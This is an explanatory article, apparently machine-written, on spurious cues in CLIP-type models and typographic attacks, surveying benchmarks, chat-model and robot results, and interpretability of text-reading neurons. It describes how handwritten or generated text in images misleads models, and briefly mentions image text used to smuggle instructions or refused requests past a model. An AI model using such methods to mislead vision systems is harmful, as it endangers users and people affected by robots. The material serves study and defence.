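# Spurious Cues and Typographic Vulnerabilities in Vision-Language Models

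## How CLIP classifies images and what counts as a spurious cue

Vision-language models are neural networks that process images and text together. People use them to search photographs by description, sort pictures into categories without first collecting examples, and, in chatbot form, answer questions about pictures. Many of them build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in 2021. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from fixed labels. ImageNet, the best-known training set, attaches one of 1,000 category names to each of 1.28 million images. CLIP instead learned from the free text that accompanies images on the web. This gave it a far wider vocabulary, but it also led to mistakes that depend on which text and images appear together on the web. CLIP may fail to recognize a cow on a beach because most cows are pictured on grass, and it may label an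 object with a word handwritten on it.

### Two encoders and one loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's embedding is similar to that of its own caption but not to those of other pictures' captions.

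The team trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, including common words and article names from the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. No annotator assigned categories. The text is whatever came with the image, which may be a description, a title or a comment.

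CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. When they replaced word prediction with a matching task, the baseline became another four times as efficient. CLIP uses this matching task, so it only has to pick the right caption from a set, not produce one.

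In mathematical terms, take a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_j$ the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product $s_{ij} = \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, or cosine similarity: 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The contrastive loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

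$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption, given image $i$ and all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image, given caption $i$ and all $N$ images. The loss is symmetric because it treats the two directions alike. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

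The factor $\alpha$ is the inverse of the temperature. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with $\alpha = 1$, even a perfect match (similarity 1) against 32,767 perfect mismatches (similarity −1) would get a probability of only 0.02%. A larger $\alpha$ spreads the similarities out. Radford and colleagues learned $\alpha$ during training, starting it at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07) and capping it at 100 to keep training stable.

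Any image feature that helps distinguish the image's caption from the others in the batch lowers the loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with the objects shown. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added matching, meaningless identifiers to the images and captions of two standard datasets. They then fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained a smaller model on it from scratch. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers, at the expense of other information in the captions, and two existing remedies only partly fixed this. Because the identifiers were artificial, the experiment shows that the loss permits such shortcuts, but not how often real web data contains cues this easy. Even without artificial cues, contrastive models make poor use of long, detailed captions, a weakness that *SuperCLIP*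 (2025) tries to fix by adding a classification objective.

The name CLIP now also covers a family of models trained in the same way. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists several, including ALIGN and the open-source OpenCLIP. It also notes that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, the web dataset on which widely used OpenCLIP models were trained. A failure shared by CLIP and OpenCLIP is therefore weaker evidence about web captions in general than a failure shared by two models with unrelated training data.

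### Zero-shot classification

CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody trained it on, by reusing the matching task. The procedure has the name zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples:

1. Write a short description for each candidate class by putting its name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}."
2. Run the text encoder on every description, which gives one embedding per class.
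3. Run the image encoder on the picture.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each class embedding, multiply by the scale $\alpha$, and convert the results into probabilities that sum to 1, just as in training.
5. Report the class with the highest probability.

Classifying images this way changes none of CLIP's weights. The text encoder turns a list of class names into embeddings, which act as the weights of a linear classifier. A user can compute these embeddings once and reuse them. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those labels.

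Suppose the picture shows an apple and the candidates are "apple" and "iPod". Say the similarities are 0.27 and 0.24. At a scale of 100 they become 27 and 24, and the probability of "apple" is

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95,$$

which leaves about 5% for "iPod". At the initial scale of about 14, the same similarities would give only 61% to 39%. Now suppose something in the picture, perhaps a paper label with "iPod" on it, raises the second similarity by 0.03 and lowers the first by 0.03. The answer flips to 95% "iPod". Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, describe such an attack in the same terms: the added text pushes the image's embedding towards the meaning of the word.

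The 95% only compares the candidates with one another. It does not show whether any of them fits the image, so a picture of a giraffe would also get two probabilities that sum to 1. A cue can change the prediction without dominating the embedding, because a shift of a few hundredths in similarity is enough if the right class was only a few hundredths ahead.

The wording of the template also changes the similarities. A bare class name can be ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog, but a text encoder without that context could as easily embed it near athletes. Bare names also differ from the training text, which usually consisted of whole sentences. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings from 80 templates,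 such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points.

### Inside the image encoder

CLIP's image encoders are either ResNet-type convolutional networks or vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which is the focus of much of the work on CLIP's internals. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. The CLIP model ViT-L/14 uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The model also places a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, in front of the patch tokens. The class token's final state represents the whole image, and CLIP maps this state linearly into the space shared by images and text.

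The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a small feed-forward network. For every token, a head assigns a weight to each token in the sequence and copies in the weighted mixture of their contents. This is how the class token gathers information from the patches. The "Large" size of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all. Each layer adds its output to the state it received, so the final class token is, up to a final rescaling, the sum of its starting value and the contributions of every head and feed-forward network. Researchers can therefore measure how much of an image's embedding came from a particular head, or switch that head off and see what changes.

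### From encoder to chatbot

A multimodal chat model joins an image encoder of this kind to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the chat model LLaVA, describes a simple way to do this. CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns the image into a set of visual features $\mathbf{Z}_v$, and a trainable matrix $\mathbf{W}$ converts them into vectors $\mathbf{H}_v$ of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these visual tokens along with the question and generates an answer.

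*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes training that keeps the CLIP encoder frozen. It updates the connecting layer first, using image-caption pairs, and later a subset of the language model's parameters. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) describes the same general pattern of encoder, connecting layer and language model, but uses newer components, the SigLIP encoder and the language model Qwen2.5. Training doesn't correct what a frozen CLIP encoder confuses or leaves out, so Wang and colleagues expect chat models that use CLIP's encoder to share its weakness to written words. The language model also adds a source of error that CLIP alone lacks, because it can produce a plausible answer from the wording of the question, whatever the visual tokens contain.

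### Spurious cues, shortcuts and groups

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the original images equally well (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and testing on images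 with the same regularities could not have distinguished them.

Which of the three is right depends on what people want from the classifier, so the word "spurious" is awkward for CLIP. CLIP was trained to match images with captions. A beach is a proper cue if the caption describes a beach, and the words on a shop sign are a proper cue if the caption repeats them. These features become spurious when someone uses the model to name the main object instead.

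A cue can also become associated with a class name when captions leave it out. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe photographs of landbirds, nearly all taken on land, with captions that mention only the bird. The loss pulls the text embedding towards whatever these images have in common, including the land. They define a bias for a spurious feature $\mathbf{u}_s$ as the case where $p(\mathbf{u}\mid\mathbf{v}) \approx p(\mathbf{u}\mid\mathbf{v},\mathbf{u}_s)$, meaning that the match between text and image behaves as if the feature were always there. They prove that such a bias shifts the classifier towards the wrong class. The proof assumes the association, so it explains the error but does not show how common it is.

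To measure a shortcut, researchers divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted birds onto backgrounds that mostly suit them:

| Group | Share of its class in training | Answer of a rule that uses only the background |
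|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 95% | Waterbird (right) |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | Landbird (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | 95% | Landbird (right) |
| Landbird on water | 5% | Waterbird (wrong) |

A rule that ignored the bird would score 95% on images drawn like the training set and 0% in two of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy, $\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$, is the accuracy in whichever group does worst, so it shows failures that a high average can hide. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the 4,795 training images and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group. The network's training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in its worst group, so the gap appeared only on new images.

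The measure only works for attributes that somebody has named in advance. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for associations that nobody has named. They rank a set of images by similarity to a query, caption all of them automatically, and check which things appear more often among the top results than in the whole set. When they queried a dataset of faces for "person" using the image-text model AIMV2, smiling faces were 12 points more common among the top results than in the whole set. On a second dataset the difference was 6 points. Of the 15 associations they could compare across the two datasets, 14 had the same sign in both.

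Even an unreliable captioner can show whether a feature is over-represented among the top results. If it detects the feature with true-positive rate $\alpha_e$ and false-positive rate $\beta_e$, the expected measured difference is $(\alpha_e - \beta_e)$ times the true one, so it has the right sign as long as the captioner does better than chance. This assumes that the error rates are the same among the top results as elsewhere, which could be false if the captioner and the model under test learned the same associations from the web. A person still has to judge whether an over-represented feature is spurious.

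### Two kinds of supervision

Fixed labels and free captions encourage models to use different cues. A model trained on ImageNet labels, for instance, benefits from encoding any feature that helps separate the 1,000 classes, but not from encoding the rest of the picture. A language-supervised model benefits from encoding the place, style, brand and any visible text, because a caption may mention any of them. Language supervision might therefore remove some shortcuts. Given the caption "a cow on a beach", the model can associate the scenery with "beach" and has less reason to associate it with "cow". Language supervision might also create shortcuts, since a model that learns to read signs may classify an object by the text on a sign attached to it. The main question about these models is whether web-scale language supervision reduces the shortcuts of label-trained classifiers or only replaces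 them with others.

Early evidence on CLIP's robustness was mixed. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much more robust to changes in the test images than ImageNet models of equal accuracy. Two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten words could often fool it, a vulnerability it believed earlier systems had not shown. Larger datasets alone were unlikely to solve the problem, since Geirhos and colleagues had already argued that shortcut opportunities do not disappear as datasets grow by orders of magnitude. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that context can influence CLIP's predictions more than content does.

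Training on captions instead of labels does not remove all shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people cannot see, such as those left by image compression and camera settings. They recompressed ImageNet so that the compression setting correlated with the class to a controlled degree. The stronger the correlation, the more the setting swayed the trained network's predictions. They then trained networks with CLIP's loss on three LAION subsets of 6.4 million images each, which differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the topic of the caption (football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots). The subset with the strongest correlation again produced the model most easily swayed by the settings. The two experiments manipulated different traces, so their results cannot be used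 to compare how vulnerable labels and captions leave a network.

Differences in training complicate any such ranking. In the same work, random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale during ImageNet training sharply reduced sensitivity to these traces, whereas Radford and colleagues had trained CLIP with random cropping alone. CLIP and an ImageNet classifier also differ in their loss and in the number and origin of their training images, so a gap in robustness between them does not by itself measure the effect of language.

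## Typographic attacks and how often they succeed

CLIP can read text in images because web captions often repeat words that are visible in the image. A typographic attack exploits this by placing a misleading word in an image so that the model reports the word instead of the object. The attacker needs only something to write with, and no computation or access to the model.

### The 2021 experiment

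In the first attacks, described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put wrong labels on household items and checked how CLIP classified them. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The team had reason to expect such mistakes because they had found units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word.

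Goh and colleagues automated the attack to measure how often it succeeds, since a few photographs can only show that it is possible. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and wrote the attack text into each one in the same font at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen internal features, then assigned each image to an ImageNet class. The features came from RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder. Without added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack counted as a success if the probe chose the target class for the altered image but not for the original.

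| Text in the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| \$\$\$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Only "shark" is part of its target's name. The other three work by association. In OpenAI's example, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank because of the dollar signs.

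These rates are for well-chosen text. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for units that responded to particular strings. They found "shark", "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library" by trying short ImageNet class names and keeping those that worked. A class name picked at random would presumably succeed less often.

Written words misled the linear probe even though it was trained on ImageNet labels and classified images without a text encoder. The image features therefore already contain the word's meaning, and training the final layer on labels does not remove it.

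Goh and colleagues compared typographic attacks with adversarial patches, which are stickers with a pattern computed to make a classifier label the image as, for example, a toaster. The typographic attacks had success rates competitive with published results for patches, although on a different model. Unlike patches, they work only on networks that have learned to read, but they are simple enough for a six-year-old to carry out.

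They also ran CLIP through a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch makes people slower and more prone to mistakes. CLIP had a very high error rate when classifying the same kind of stimuli by colour. It uses the same amount of computation on every image, so unlike a person it can't take longer over a hard one. The analogy is loose because a person taking the test knows that the question is about the ink, while in zero-shot classification only the wording of the class descriptions indicates the task.

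### Photographs with handwritten notes

Showing what an ordinary word does to CLIP-type models in general takes more than four hand-picked strings and one model. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *SCAM* (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models). Nine people using nine different smartphones photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street, each beside a sticky note with one unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. The set has 1,162 photographs, 660 object labels and 206 attack words, from "knife" and "lion" to traffic terms such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

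Westerhoff and colleagues made two edited versions of each photograph. In the clean version, they painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the synthetic version, they digitally put the same word back in a standard font and the colour of the original ink. The scene is identical in all three images, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

They then ran zero-shot classification with only two candidates per image, the object and the written word. This makes the clean task very easy, and low scores should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% on the clean photographs to 40.1% on those with handwritten notes, so it chose the written word over the object in about six out of ten photographs. If the word were not a candidate, the note could still disturb the answer, but the model could not report the word.

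Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points on average across the 99 CLIP-type models. Thirteen of them, all with clean accuracies of only 73 to 91%, lost less than a point or gained a little, probably because they never learned to read well enough to be fooled. The other 86 lost about 30 points on average. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of those 86 and for several chat models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested on the same images.

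| Model | Clean | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.1 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
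| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The number of parameters made no visible difference among the CLIP-type models, but training data mattered considerably. OpenAI's original models did much worse than the rest at every size. Larger notes lowered scores more, and models with smaller image patches generally scored lower. Of two "Base" models trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and the one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%. Smaller patches may make the writing easier to read.

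Two older datasets of photographs with misleading words provide a check on the SCAM results. PAINT has 110 images, and RTA-100 has 1,000, with 100 objects and 100 attack words. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 40.0% on PAINT and 36.9% on RTA-100, so its result on SCAM does not depend on one set of photographs. The LAION-2B model of the same size scored 59.1% and 56.4%. SCAM is better for measuring a drop in score because neither older dataset has matched clean versions, and a single image in PAINT changes the score by almost a percentage point.

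### Are digital words a fair substitute?

Most experiments on typographic attacks add the words by computer, because photographing large numbers of real notes is slow. Westerhoff and colleagues used SCAM's matched versions to check whether this is a valid substitute, and they conclude that it is. Their counts support this conclusion, with some qualifications.

CLIP-type models with at least 90% clean accuracy predicted the handwritten word instead of the object on about 359 images on average. The digital version of the same word also succeeded on 341 of these, and on another 154 where handwriting had failed. A digital test therefore catches nearly every image on which handwriting succeeds, but it overstates the damage, with a mean drop in accuracy of 36 points against 26 for handwriting.

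Chat models have similar average accuracy under handwritten attack (72%) and digital attack (74%), but the errors often fall on different images. Only 201 of the 325 photographs on which handwriting succeeded also fooled the average chat model in digital form. Digital words are therefore good enough for estimating a chat model's overall vulnerability, but rather poor for predicting its response to a particular photograph.

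An experiment by Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, suggests that the substitution depends much more on what legible text means than on how it looks. They gave two chat models 600 image-question pairs with misleading text and then altered only the text. Accuracy averaged 57.1% with the original misleading text and 88.9% on clean images. Blurring the word, fading it, tilting it, shrinking it or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or destroying its meaning, for instance by replacing "pen" with "object" or by scrambling letters, raised it to 86.6%. The changes in appearance were mild (the tilt was six degrees), so the experiment doesn't show that illegible writing would mislead the models.

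### From CLIP to chat models

LLaVA gets its visual features from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder that scored 33.9% on the handwritten photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues asked chat models which entity an image depicts, with the object and the written word as the two answer choices. Accuracy fell 39 points for the 7B version of LLaVA (whose language model has about seven billion parameters), 41 points for the 13B version, and only 14 points for the 34B version.

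All three have the same encoder, so the 34B model's advantage must arise after the encoder. CLIP's own classification uses a single image embedding, whereas the language model receives a long series of visual features, which can preserve information about both the object and the writing. They evidently do, since the 34B model answers correctly on 85% of photographs, compared with 34% for the encoder's own similarity scores. A stronger language model seems better able to distinguish a clock from a note beside it. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images, LLaVA models of this generation scored 63.8 to 65.2% at 7B and 69.3% at 34B, so the larger model's advantage doesn't come from reading less well.

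Larger models aren't always safer. The 34B model uses a language model from a different family, Yi, so size isn't the only thing that changed. The 13B version did no better than the 7B one, and an 8B version built on Llama 3 did worst of all, at 39.5%. Google's Gemma 3 models are similarly uneven, scoring 58.1% at 4B, 52.0% at 12B and 81.7% at 27B. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, well below the 34B LLaVA.

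It is also harder than it looks to prove that chat models inherit this vulnerability from their encoders. If the encoder were the whole problem, a more robust one should help. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a 7B LLaVA with CLIPA, a different ViT-L/14 that on its own loses 25 points to handwritten notes, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. The resulting chat model scored 45.5% under attack, against 54.7% for the original. It was also worse on clean images (89.7% against 97.2%) and on other benchmarks. They ran this experiment once, with one small language model and no tuning, so it mostly shows that a robust encoder doesn't automatically make a robust chat model.

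Westerhoff and colleagues also added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their question, but the models remained about as vulnerable as before.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the most robust chat models in SCAM, date from 2024 and 2025. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) tested models from 2026 on video in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. They overlaid the frames with text pointing to a specific wrong answer and counted how often the model gave that answer.

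Success rates depend heavily on the question. On MMA-Bench, where the model must name what it sees from 49 classes, the on-screen text succeeded in 2.6% of cases with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 50.3% with the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about a video and its sound, the text succeeded in 56.7% of cases with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Without any attack, the two Gemini models picked the wrong answers promoted by the text about 10% of the time.

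The apple-and-iPod mistake has almost disappeared in these two models, but the broader weakness remains. The most likely reason is that a written hint has more influence when a model is less certain of its answer. Without interference, both models answer about 97% of the visual MMA-Bench questions correctly, but only 67 to 69% of the WorldSense questions. Relying on a caption when the images are ambiguous may also be a reasonable policy, since many videos have informative captions, but attackers can exploit it.

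Chen and Ghadiyaram also put the wrong answer into the text prompt instead of the image. On WorldSense, this succeeded 53.8% of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 46.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, about as often as on-screen text.

Multiple-choice tests such as SCAM's name the attack word among the options, which draws attention to it. The attack still worked when Lu and colleagues removed the options in an experiment on 1,810 image-question pairs. Replacing the attack word with an irrelevant one raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 points for LLaVA-OneVision.

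Researchers have meanwhile made the text itself harder to resist. *SceneTAP* plans the wording and its position together, so that the text looks as if it belongs in the scene. Self-generated attacks use a vision-language model to write misleading text that suits the particular image. Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of four chat models, in percent, under both kinds of attack and on SCAM:

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | Scene-coherent text | Self-generated text |
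|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

These figures are accuracies under attack, and the models would get some of the questions wrong without one. The 600-pair experiment, which drew equally on the three sets, gives an idea of how many. Two of these models averaged 88.9% on its clean images, so even if they made no errors on the other two sets, they must have averaged at least 67% on the clean versions of the self-generated one. Their low accuracy under attack, 11 to 17%, is therefore mostly due to the attack. GPT-4.1-mini, which handwritten notes hardly affect, gets little more than half of these questions right. A high score on SCAM doesn't show much beyond a model's ability to ignore an unrelated word on a sticky note.

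Wang and colleagues attack a set of images with a different word in each, because a repeated word is easy to notice. The web artifact attacks of Qraitem and colleagues belong to a broader group that, according to Chen and Ghadiyaram, includes logos and text only weakly related to the picture. The "meow" and dollar-sign attacks of 2021 were early examples of this group.

For chat models, however, some stray words do little harm. In the 1,810-pair experiment, Lu and colleagues sorted replacement words by whether they were relevant to the question and whether they matched the image. Irrelevant words left accuracy close to its clean level, whether or not they matched the image. Relevant words that did not match the image lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points more than relevant words that did.

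Text in an image can also act as an instruction, for example by giving the model a new task or spelling out a harmful request that it would refuse as typed text.

### Robots

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this with a simulated household robot that had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker bearing the object's name on a flat surface along the robot's expected path, closer to its starting point than the real object. Unlike the label in the apple attack, which hides an object behind a wrong name, this sticker is meant to be mistaken for the object it names.

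Iranmanesh and Liu started from a robot that was not vulnerable, because its detector, DETIC, does not respond to written words. They added the weakness to imitate robots that rely on CLIP. In their version, DETIC still finds the objects and their positions, and a frozen CLIP encoder compares each cropped object with the goal description. If the similarity exceeds 0.28, the robot marks the crop as its goal. Ordinary objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the right object between 0.28 and 0.30. A sticker with the right word scores in the same range as the right object, so no threshold can separate them.

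The robot then stores the label in a three-dimensional map of the home, which it consults for the rest of the task. In several runs, it classified the sticker, moved away for some seconds, then came back and grasped it without checking the label again.

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs, or 67.8%. In 37 of the 40, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife that lay in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the writing was visible in the background of the cropped image of the knife. In the 19 failed runs, the robot never saw the sticker clearly enough for the similarity to exceed the threshold.

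Iranmanesh and Liu selected the 59 runs from the benchmark's 1,199. They kept only those in which the unattacked robot either completed the task (10 runs) or failed only at putting the object down (49 runs), because they could not attribute to a sticker failures that happened without one. In 860 of the 1,199 runs, the robot never found its object. The 67.8% rate therefore applies to a robot that was otherwise doing well, in a simulator, with a CLIP component that the experimenters designed. They first confirmed that stickers could mislead EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent built on CLIP. They also cite CHAI, an attack that optimises the wording and look of its signs, which had success rates above 87% against real robotic vehicles.

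Chat models that choose a robot's next task are also vulnerable to typographic attacks. Chen and Ghadiyaram gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B two camera images and a spoken instruction, then asked it to choose among ten tasks. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. When a second voice named a competing task, the model chose that task in 50 trials. When matching text also appeared in the front camera's image, it did so in 140. They did not test the text without the second voice, so the effect of the text alone is unknown.

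## The neurons and attention heads that read text in images

The typographic attacks of 2021 came out of research into what individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to. Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, the convolutional model they later attacked. In this work, a neuron is one channel of the last convolutional layer, and its activation is a number that rises when the image contains what the neuron detects.

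Some of these neurons respond to a concept in almost any visual form. The first one OpenAI presented fires for a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, whether drawn or played by someone in costume. In 2005, neuroscientists had recorded a similar neuron in a human brain. It responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Goh and colleagues borrowed the term "multimodal neuron" from that work. By contrast, a person detector they examined in Inception v1, a network trained on labeled images, fires for photographed faces but not significantly for drawings of faces or for text.

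### How the neurons were identified

One tool was feature visualization. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible, which gives a picture of what the neuron prefers. A neuron with several unrelated-looking triggers is a problem for this method, because the optimisation either blends them into a muddle or settles on one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards one theme at a time, such as text, faces or logos. They trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs, and then maximised

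$$f(g(x)) + \mathbf{w}^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big),$$

where $g(x)$ holds the lower-layer activations for image $x$, $f$ turns them into the neuron's activation, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the probe's weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The second term rewards lower-layer features that both belong to the theme and drive the neuron. With the text theme, the procedure draws the letters that excite the neuron.

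The team also collected dataset examples, the real images on which a neuron fires most strongly. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov first noticed the Spider-Man neuron this way. The strongest examples can make a neuron look more selective than it is, so for a few neurons the team had a person label hundreds of images from all levels of activation without knowing how strongly each image activated the neuron. For a neuron associated with Donald Trump, more than 90% of the images with the highest activations had to do with him, while those with weaker activations included associates such as Mike Pence.

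A third test is the most relevant to reading. The team fed the image encoder pictures of English words and recorded which words affected each neuron most. The neuron that responds to piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. One that responds to waste containers also responded to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and to necklaces, which is harder to explain.

In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the team judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64 to 88%), 18% to respond to several unrelated things that each made sense, and 6% to be obscure. Studying neurons one at a time misses concepts that no single neuron represents. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suspects that the information lies along a direction spread over many neurons.

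### From neuron to label

To trace how a written word leads to a wrong answer, one needs to know which neurons count towards which class. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe, in which a penalty drives most of the weights to zero. The probe used an average of three neurons per ImageNet class, few enough for a person to inspect every weight. Its top five guesses included the right class 56.4% of the time, which is low by modern standards, so the probe is only a simplified model of CLIP's classification.

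Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, fires for pictures of piggy banks and for the string "\$\$\$". The classifier adds the neuron's activation to the score for "piggy bank" whether it came from an object or from text. Dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog can therefore make the classifier label the photograph a piggy bank.

Zero-shot classification works similarly, with weights that come from the text encoder. If one ignores where in the image things are, the score for a text is approximately

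$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, \mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}\|},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}$ is the vector of neuron activations, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ the embedding of the text and $W$ a fixed matrix. For a given text, $W\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ is a list of weights, one per neuron. Goh and colleagues checked this approximation by intervening. They ran the model on a blank image, artificially raised the neuron that the formula ranked highest for an emotion word, and confirmed that the word's score went up. So neurons in this layer do influence the label. The experiment says nothing about how the letters on a sticky note came to excite a neuron in the first place, which happens in the layers below.

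### Where the written word appears in a vision transformer

Vision transformers are better suited to that question because researchers can examine each attention head's contribution to the class token separately. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) searches for text descriptions that account for most of the variation in the output of each of 64 late heads. This is possible because the heads' contributions lie in the space CLIP shares between images and text. Some heads turn out to have quite specific roles.

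Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, applied head-level analysis to typographic attacks. They printed a wrong class name at a random position on each image of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At each layer of five OpenCLIP models, from "Base" to "bigG", they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word.

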